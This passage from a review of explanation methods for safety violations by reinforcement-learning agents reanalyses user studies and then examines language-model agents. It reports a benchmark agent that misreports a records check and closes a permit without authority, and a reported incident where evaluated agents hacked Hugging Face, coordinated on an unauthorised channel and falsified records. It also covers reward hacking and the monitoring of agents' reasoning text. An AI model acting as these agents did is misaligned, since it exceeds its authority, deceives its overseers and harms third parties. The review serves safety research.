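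For the short-route robot, the formula assigns the whole 10% to E and nothing to J. The engineer therefore also has to trace the paths into E and recompute the rate after changing each decision along them, which identifies J as a place where a repair would work. Testing the inputs and the reward there finally separates the two robots with equal rates:

| | Lamp robot | Risk-taking robot |
|---|---|---|
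| Violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Largest contribution | E | E |
| Decision to repair | J | J |
| Effect of switching off the lamp | Takes the long route | None |
| Effect of training with a fall penalty of 60 | None | Takes the long route |

Such an explanation is hard to produce. Computing the contributions requires a model of the environment or good estimates of minimal risk, and a critic trained on policy risk doesn't provide those estimates. The tests require a simulator in which the engineer can set the lamp and the rail separately. They also require someone to suspect the lamp, or a search over enough inputs to include it.

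## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can be accurate without teaching its readers anything. To find out what people learn, researchers show them explanations of an agent and then ask them questions about the agent. Most of these studies concern an agent's goals or skill. The main exception is Shefin and colleagues' study of xSRL, in which they asked people about an agent's safety.

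### The xSRL study

Shefin and colleagues divided 270 people into nine groups of 30. Some were second-year students at the researchers' university, and the rest came from Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. Each group saw one of three kinds of explanation for one of three repaired agents. The local explanation gave the task value and the policy risk at selected moments. The global explanation was a CAPS graph, and the combined explanation was the full xSRL graph.

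Participants first read about the Navigation 2 task, the safety constraint, possible attacks and the meaning of the value estimates. They then watched three videos. In the first the agent reached its goal, in the second it failed under attack, and in the third it reached the goal under attack with the help of a safety method. They answered three questions about an unsafe agent, which was under attack without protection, and the same three about a safe one, which had the safety method:

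1. What will the agent probably do in a state with high risk?
2. Why did it choose that action?
3. Will it reach the goal safely?

A fourth question asked which of the two agents was safer. Participants earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The average scores on the first three questions were:

| Explanation | Unsafe agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% (130 of 270) | 68.88% (186 of 270) |
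| Global | 60.37% (163 of 270) | 73.7% (199 of 270) |
| Combined | 60.37% (163 of 270) | 77.4% (209 of 270) |

Shefin and colleagues report only the percentages. The counts can be calculated because 90 people saw each kind of explanation and each person answered three questions per agent.

The researchers predicted that the combined explanation would do better than either of the others for both types of agent, and they conclude that it was the most effective and that the results confirm their prediction. But it tied with the global explanation for unsafe agents, and for safe agents it led by only 10 answers in 270. Even if all the answers were independent, two equally good explanations would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Answers from the same person are probably related, which makes the gap even weaker evidence. In the paper's introduction, the researchers are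 more cautious and call the accuracy of the two explanations comparable.

The evidence against the local explanation is stronger. For unsafe agents, people gave 33 fewer correct answers with it than with either graph. If the answers were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. In the worst case, where each person gets all three answers right or all three wrong, it would do so about 10% of the time. So the local explanation probably helped people less when the agent was unsafe, which is when they most need to understand it.

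People also scored higher on the safe agents than on the unsafe ones, whichever explanation they saw. Shefin and colleagues suggest this is because people could watch the risk estimate rise and then fall as a safe agent acted. That can't be the whole reason, because people who saw the CAPS graph showed the same pattern without any risk estimates. Perhaps many participants assumed that an agent would avoid danger and succeed. They would then do well on the safe agents and badly on the unsafe ones without learning anything from the explanation.

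### A misprint and where the lead comes from

Shefin and colleagues also give the scores for each repaired agent separately. Each cell covers 90 answers, and the counts are again derived from the percentages:

| Repaired agent | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 74.44% (67) | 80% (72) | 81.1% (73) |
| RRL-MF | 68.8% (62) | 40.2% (see below) | 78.9% (71) |
| SQRL | 63.3% (57) | 73.3% (66) | 72.2% (65) |
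| Total implied by the averages | 186 | 199 | 209 |

The averages in the local and combined columns match the individual figures exactly. The average in the global column doesn't, because with 40.2% for RRL-MF it would be about 64.5%, not 73.7%. A score of 40.2% is also impossible with 90 answers, since 36 correct answers make 40.0% and 37 make 41.1%. An average of 73.7% requires 61 correct answers for RRL-MF, or 67.8%. The incorrect 40.2% appears in both the preprint and the version that Shefin and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

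With the misprint, the combined explanation appears to lead the global one by almost 39 percentage points for RRL-MF. The corrected lead is 11 points, or 10 answers. The combined explanation is one answer ahead for AdvExRL and one behind for SQRL, so its whole lead for safe agents comes from the two groups of 30 people who saw RRL-MF.

Shefin and colleagues also predicted that people would understand AdvExRL and RRL-MF better than SQRL, because those two agents have a separate safety policy. With the corrected figure, people answered 212 of 270 questions correctly for AdvExRL, 194 for RRL-MF and 188 for SQRL. RRL-MF's score is much closer to SQRL's than to AdvExRL's, and people who saw the global graph did worse on RRL-MF than on SQRL, so the separate policy may not be what made AdvExRL easier to understand.

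### Choosing the safer agent

The fourth question is closest to a decision that somebody might have to make in practice. These are the shares of each group that picked the repaired agent as the safer one:

| Repaired agent | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |
| All three (derived) | 70% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

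The combined explanation again did no better than the global one, with 73 correct choices out of 90 against 76. The local explanation did badly only for AdvExRL, where 12 of 30 people chose correctly, fewer than expected from guessing. For the other two agents, it did as well as the graphs.

That result is odd because the same 30 people had answered 74.44% of the earlier questions about AdvExRL correctly, the best score of any local group. AdvExRL also withstood the attack best. People can evidently answer questions about an agent's actions and motives and still misjudge whether it is safer than another agent, so testing the first ability is a poor substitute for testing the second.

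Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people were right. Shefin and colleagues report that 52.6% of answers had a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 in the local group for AdvExRL, where most people were wrong, compared with 44.83% in the global group for RRL-MF, where 90% were right. None of the nine confidence figures corresponds to a whole number of people out of 30, so it is unclear which answers they cover.

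### What the xSRL comparison leaves open

The groups differed in more than whether their explanation was local or global. A local explanation covers one state, so Shefin and colleagues had to choose which states to explain, and they chose those with the highest estimated risk. The local groups saw two numbers at a few dangerous moments, while the others saw a graph of the whole route. The graphs may have helped because they were global, because people find diagrams easier to understand than value estimates, or because they showed more.

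Another problem is that every participant had watched videos of the agent failing under attack and succeeding with a safety method, which largely answered the third and fourth questions. The graphs also showed the outcome, and Shefin and colleagues think that this influenced people's choice of the safer agent. The videos didn't make the answers clear to everyone, as the 40% shows. But no group watched the videos without an explanation, so the study can't show how much any explanation added.

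The "why" question was also easier than a real investigation. Participants had to decide whether the agent acted to reach its goal, to avoid a risk or because of an attack. "To reach the goal" would be a correct answer for both the lamp robot and the risk-taking robot at J, although the two need opposite repairs. The unsafe agent failed while an adversary was replacing some of its actions, so participants never had to explain a violation caused by the agent's own reward or mistakes.

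### When the local explanation wins

In another paper, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the local explanation helped participants more than the global one. Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized. After screening, 127 people remained in the driving study and 159 in a second study with Pac-Man.

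Each person saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or moments sampled at random from the agent's runs. Two of the four groups saw these as short videos, and the other two saw still images with bars that split the expected reward into its parts. The bars improved people's answers in both studies. Showing important moments rather than random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars brought no overall improvement.

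The combination did best in one hard case, a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Important moments with bars | 55% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% |
| Important moments as videos | 26% |
| Random moments as videos | 18% |

The margins of error for the first two rows overlap, so this is only a hint that combining helps with close calls. The combined group also did not get the videos, so it did not have everything the other groups had.

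In an earlier study with 133 participants, three of the four researchers paired HIGHLIGHTS clips with saliency maps. Clips of important moments helped people work out the strategies of three Pac-Man agents, but adding the maps made no significant difference. Septon and colleagues suggest that a map shows what an agent attends to but not how that affects its decision, which is hard for laypeople to infer.

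Neither study measured safety. In the driving study, agents lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars showed only the three positive rewards. A participant could therefore learn that an agent strongly favored speed without learning how it weighed a collision.

The two sets of results are consistent if people do well when an explanation shows the answer to their question. Reward bars show the agent's priorities, and Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited their task too well. A graph shows where a run ends, which helps people judge whether the agent will succeed. A general ranking of local and global explanations would therefore mean little without the question that people had to answer.

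### Spotting a faulty agent

Saliency maps have helped people find a fault when the fault was reliance on a visible object. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a test with two agents that played Breakout. One was overfit, meaning it had learned something that worked only under its training conditions. It relied on green dots that gave it hints, much as the lamp robot relies on the lamp. After watching videos without maps, 67.7% of participants thought this agent mainly used the ball. After watching the same videos with maps, 67.7% named the dots. Participants generally said the maps had led them to see the other agent as more robust.

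This is encouraging for faults like the lamp robot's, although everyone saw the maps second and the agent's fault was obvious. The maps made the healthy agent slightly harder to understand. The share of people who named the ball as its main source of information fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the agent also tracked the paddle and the bricks.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. The fourth goal makes the study relevant to safety because it tests whether people notice an agent that is trying to get killed. Each of 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, trying to identify the agent's goal.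 Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the video helped people do clearly better than guessing across the goals. Most of the reward forecast's lead came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. With the forecast, they identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

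Even with the video, only 45 of 100 answers about the self-destructive agent were right, and 21 said it was trying to survive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was that this agent was eating dots. People who saw only the next action chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, though each was the correct answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is pursuing a sensible goal. If so, an explanation of a dangerous agent has to overcome that belief as well as supply information. The same preference may also account for the weak scores for unsafe agents in the xSRL study.

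### Trust and taking control

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often overconfident. More confident answers were more likely to be correct when participants were given the video, but less likely to be correct when they were given the sentence about the next action. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easy they found the task did not correlate with their accuracy.

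Other studies also found a gap between what people like and what helps them. Septon and colleagues' reward bars improved people's answers but left them no more confident or satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS clips did. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about a team of agents better with a new kind of summary than with separate graphs, but rated the summary only slightly higher. The people who saw ACTER's alternative actions became more confident but no more accurate. Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works, and they could be misleading about safety, since an explanation that makes people feel well informed may also make them stop checking.

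Overtrust means relying on an agent where it is likely to fail. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) measured something close to this by asking people when they would take control. The study showed people the agent's critical states, defined as those where it strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. A user could then notice that an action is wrong or that a dangerous situation is missing from the list.

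The first experiment used the video game Pong and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that were either correct or contained one planted error, and the sixth learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent much less. When a critical state was missing, their ratings hardly changed, and they took control only slightly more often, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a serious weakness for explaining violations, because if a robot has never learned about an edge, the edge will be missing from its list of critical states, and people tended to overlook such omissions.

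Some people also distrusted the agent when it was sound. Almost half of the people who had seen it act correctly in a critical state would still have taken control in a similar one.

The second experiment compared two driving policies. One crashed about once in 700 steps. The other, which had trained for less time, crashed about once in 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both policies. For each policy, some people saw ten critical states, others saw ten random states, and the rest saw a one-minute recording. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also trusted the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant.

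Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states help people adjust their trust, which seems right for the comparison between the two drivers. But people who saw critical states were also less willing to take control overall, including from the driver that crashed more. Whether this was overtrust depends on whether they would have stepped in where that driver fails. The main test pools seven traffic situations, so it can't separate well-placed interventions from general wariness. Participants also only said what they would do, so nobody knows how many crashes they would have prevented.

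The xSRL study provides little evidence about trust. Shefin and colleagues say their questions test it, but the questions measure comprehension, and no participant had to decide whether to rely on an agent.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who it is for. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an explanation for debugging may help a researcher but not an ordinary user who needs to know when to trust the agent. xSRL is meant to help developers find and repair weaknesses, but the people who tested it were students and online participants, and none of their tasks involved a repair. There is no user study of the shield trees of Rieder and colleagues.

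### A more direct test

Some newer study designs would fill part of the gap. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who received none, and measured how well they recognised the cause of a failure separately from how much they trusted the agent. This comparison can show whether an explanation adds anything to watching the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move and had to say which explanations contained hallucinations, claims that a language model had made up. This check matters for safety because a fluent but false account of a violation could lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault.

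To test explanations of violations, one could ask engineers which repair the lamp robot and the risk-taking robot each need. One group would see only recordings, in which the two robots behave identically. The other groups would also get a local explanation, a global one or both, and some of the explanations would be false. Retraining the robots with the chosen repairs would then show how many falls each explanation had prevented, regardless of what the engineers thought of it.

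## Explaining violations by language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text. It reads an instruction, calls software tools such as a file manager, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers usually train the underlying model partly by reinforcement learning, so one can ask why the agent broke a constraint, as with a robot, but the constraint, the state and much of the evidence are text.

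### Constraints and states made of text

The agent's state at step $t$ is its whole history $h_t$, which contains the instructions, every message and tool result so far, and the agent's own earlier outputs. Its policy gives each possible next output a probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. Long histories almost never repeat exactly, so recorded runs can't show how often the agent goes wrong in a given state. Grouping similar histories first requires deciding what counts as similar.

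The constraint on a language-model agent is often a sentence saying what it may do, such as "prepare recommendations, but finalise nothing without confirmation", so someone has to judge whether a run broke it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. In each scenario, a second language model played a user who pressed the agent to overstep its limits, for up to four turns. The simulation recorded every call to a forbidden tool, and another language model, GPT-5.4, read the whole run and labelled it safe or unsafe. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs.

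These labels are less certain than a label for whether a robot fell. Three other language models also judged the runs, and each of the four judges agreed with the record of forbidden tool calls in only about 81% to 85% of cases. An agent can, for example, ignore a correction without calling any forbidden tool. Pairs of human annotators agreed on only 128 of 160 runs, and GPT-5.4 gave the same label in 109 of those 128.

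### Annotating one run

Jia and colleagues explain a violation by annotating its trace, the record of messages, tool calls and results. They mark what triggered the violation, the first unsafe decision, the boundary the agent crossed and a safe alternative. This is a local explanation because it compares one decision with another the agent could have made.

In one run, an agent had to prepare a status update for a building permit. A summary stated that all inspections had passed, but the source records showed that the building still needed a second fire-safety inspection. The agent looked up the records but reported that it had found no discrepancy. When the user pressed it to update the permit, it moved the permit to final closeout. The annotation marks the user's last message as the trigger and the closeout as the first unsafe decision. The safe alternative was to leave the permit pending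 and ask a supervisor.

The closeout was the first step outside the agent's authority, but the false report came a turn earlier. The user relied on that report in their last message, which began "If your check did not surface a discrepancy". As with the robot's choice at J, the earlier decision may be the better one to fix.

It is also unclear whether the agent saw the pending inspection. Jia and colleagues print what appears to be the same run twice, but report in only one version that the lookup showed the inspection. If it did, the agent misreported the result, and an engineer would repair the agent. If the lookup returned no such detail, the agent treated an empty check as a successful one, and the engineer might repair the tool instead.

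### From 170 runs to four causes

Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs in this way and grouped them by primary cause, which turns the local explanations into a global one:

| Primary cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about authority | 48 |
| Giving in to the user's pressure | 40 |
| Misreading the context | 29 |
| Too little reasoning about consequences | 26 |
| Other causes | 27 |

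The first four causes cover 143 runs, or 84%. No run lasted more than four turns, and in 93 runs the first unsafe behaviour came within the first two. Jia and colleagues point out that more than half of the failures emerged before any extended interaction, but an even spread over four turns would also put about half of them in the first two. In a separate test of 180 scenarios, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%. For scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, the share rose from 62.9% to 80%.

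The 170 runs are not a representative sample. Fifty come from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and only two from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how often each model fails. Individual models' profiles may not show how the models differ, either. Weak reasoning about authority caused nine of GPT-4o-mini's ten failures, but it also caused 26 of the 32 failures in scenarios about authority, so GPT-4o-mini's profile could simply reflect which scenarios were in its sample.

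Many of the causes also repeat what the scenario was designed to provoke. All 19 failures in scenarios about misread intentions are attributed to misreading the context, and all 13 in scenarios about drifting objectives are attributed to objective drift. When the scenarios about flattery and misleading context are included, the cause nearly restates the scenario's category in 54 of 57 runs. An engineer who already knows the category learns little from such a label.

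### Who assigned the causes, and did anyone test them?

Jia and colleagues don't say whether people or a language model assigned the causes. Their human annotators checked the safe and unsafe labels but not the causes, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have chosen the same causes.

The analysis also includes no reruns with a supposed cause removed. This matters most for the 40 runs attributed to pressure. The simulated user was meant to apply pressure in every scenario, so its presence alone can't explain why pressure was the main cause in these runs and not in the other 130.

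In one relevant intervention, the main experiment ran every agent through each scenario under two instructions. The first was a statement that the agent was trusted to operate independently within its normal scope. The second replaced this with a warning that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that the agent must watch for safety risks. The warning made most agents safer, although it helped much less in scenarios with misleading information or long chains of steps. The wording of an agent's authority therefore affects some violations. But no runs used a neutral instruction, so part of the improvement may come from removing the statement of trust. The comparison also uses averages, so it can't confirm what caused a violation in any particular run.

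To test directly whether pressure from the user contributed to the violation, researchers could restore the permit agent's history to just before the closeout, replace the user's last message with a neutral request, and sample the agent's next action perhaps 50 times. One safe rerun would prove little, because these agents' outputs are normally partly random. If closeouts became much rarer than in 50 reruns with the original message, the pressure contributed. Another 50 reruns that restated the pending inspection would test whether the agent had misread the records. Since all the tools are simulated, these tests should be fairly easy to run.

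### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of a real incident in July 2026 had far more data but could run fewer tests. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release.

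OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the researchers could examine only the week around the attack, while OpenAI's own report also covers what came before and after. The researchers' report and OpenAI's are not independent evidence, because OpenAI supplied the researchers' data and drew on their findings.

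Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised channel, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely agent for six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A pattern found in that set could easily have resulted from the search terms.

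The obvious motive was to steal answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* attributes this explanation to OpenAI's first account of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Part of their evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A language model tagged every motive it found in their transcripts:

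| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program that their own task concerned | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The tags barely separate the first two motives. When the language model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scoring program to about 60% and solutions or records to about 30%. The investigators believe these two were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the tags carefully.

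The agents' behaviour as a group is stronger evidence. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. About two days before the attack, they had worked out the answers that the test expected, so they had little need to steal them. They kept going because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Their behaviour would have baffled someone who knew only the real scoring rules, but their reasoning text made it understandable.

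Agents' concern for their own scores doesn't explain all of their behavior. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the results. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain training tasks, which might explain this. But the investigation excluded the effects of training, so it can't provide the kind of explanation D'BEAST gives for a driving agent. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations to cover this question.

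The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their scope, but Wijk and colleagues looked for statements showing this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't give a reliable rate. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Stating the scope more clearly would probably not have helped agents like this one. A label such as "weak reasoning about authority" could cover both an agent that misjudges its authority and one that judges it correctly and carries on. These agents need different repairs, as do the lamp robot and the risk-taking robot.

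Wijk and colleagues rightly call their answers preliminary. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

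The investigators had no access to the main model after the incident and couldn't rerun it, so nobody tested whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable, or if the agents had known that the scoring program would not read their transcripts. Their account of the agents' motive fits the evidence well, but it remains an interpretation.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

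An agent's reasoning text seems to provide a ready-made local explanation of its behavior. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes reading such text to find reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. METR concluded that the agents knew users did not want this and did it anyway. It considers reading this text a promising way to detect reasoning about complex harmful actions.

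It is easier to detect an agent's plan than to explain why the agent formed it. Suppose the lamp robot could write out its reasoning and produced the sentence "The rail is up, so the short route is safe." This would reveal a false belief that is not visible in its ordinary runs, but not that the lamp caused it. An engineer who trusted the sentence might replace a working rail sensor. Finding the cause would still require switching off the lamp.

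The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident give mixed evidence on whether an agent's written reasoning predicts its actions. One agent estimated that an experiment posed too great a risk to its own task and cancelled it minutes before it would have finished. Another asked the other agents whether it could email a dataset's owner, received an objection, wrote that it would not send the email and seems to have kept to that. In both cases the reasoning matched the action. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns in the reasoning rarely limited what agents did, so predictions based only on those concerns would often have been wrong.

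Even a perfect match would not show that the reasoning caused the action, because training could have produced both. One could test this by editing the reasoning and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent acts the same way regardless of the edits, the edited part is not causing the action. One could also change the fact the agent cites as its reason, for example by telling it truthfully how the scoring works.

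The text may also be less reliable if the agent has learned that someone grades its reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found no agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scoring program, although some falsified records of their actions. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been unusually informative, and other agents' reasoning may be less so.

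### Model checking with a language model as the policy

Model checking avoids the question of whether to trust the reasoning, because it uses only the actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extend COOL-MC to policies of the form

$$\pi(s)=O\big(f(I(s))\big).$$

Here $I$ turns a state into a written prompt, $f$ is the language model and $O$ extracts an action from its output. The rest of the method stays the same. The experiments used a frozen lake with 16 cells, a taxi that must not run out of fuel and a simplified stock market. The language models were openly available and can run on a local machine. They generally did worse than ordinary reinforcement-learning policies.

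The result is exact for the model, prompt and parser combined, so any of the three could cause a violation. In the stock-market task, for instance, an illegal choice counts as "hold". If the agent goes bankrupt, an engineer would need the model's original answers to tell a bad decision from an illegal one.

Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, which limits the result further. If a model would choose a dangerous action in 2% of its answers to some prompt, then with a fixed seed it chooses that action either every time or, for most seeds, never. The checker would therefore usually miss the danger. Including every possible answer would require the probability of each, which the software that ran the models did not provide.

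A bigger obstacle is that the permit agent's decision could depend on everything in the conversation, whereas the prompt in the lake task contains a fixed description and the agent's current position. With only ten possible user messages and ten possible agent outputs per turn, four turns produce 100 million histories. Fixing the seed leaves one possible output per history and cuts the total to 10,000, but it still reaches ten billion after ten turns, and real users can write far more than ten different messages.

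One could shrink the problem by tracking only a few facts, such as whether the agent has checked the records, whether a supervisor has confirmed and whether the permit is closed. The rule "never close the permit before confirmation" is easy to write as a formula over these facts, and a program could check it on any recorded run without a judge. Predicting violations is harder, because the agent's choice also depends on the rest of the conversation. Both just before and just after the user's last message, the agent had checked the records, nobody had confirmed and the permit was open. The agent then closed the permit. A model built from these facts would treat the two moments as the same state, so it could not show whether the message made a difference.
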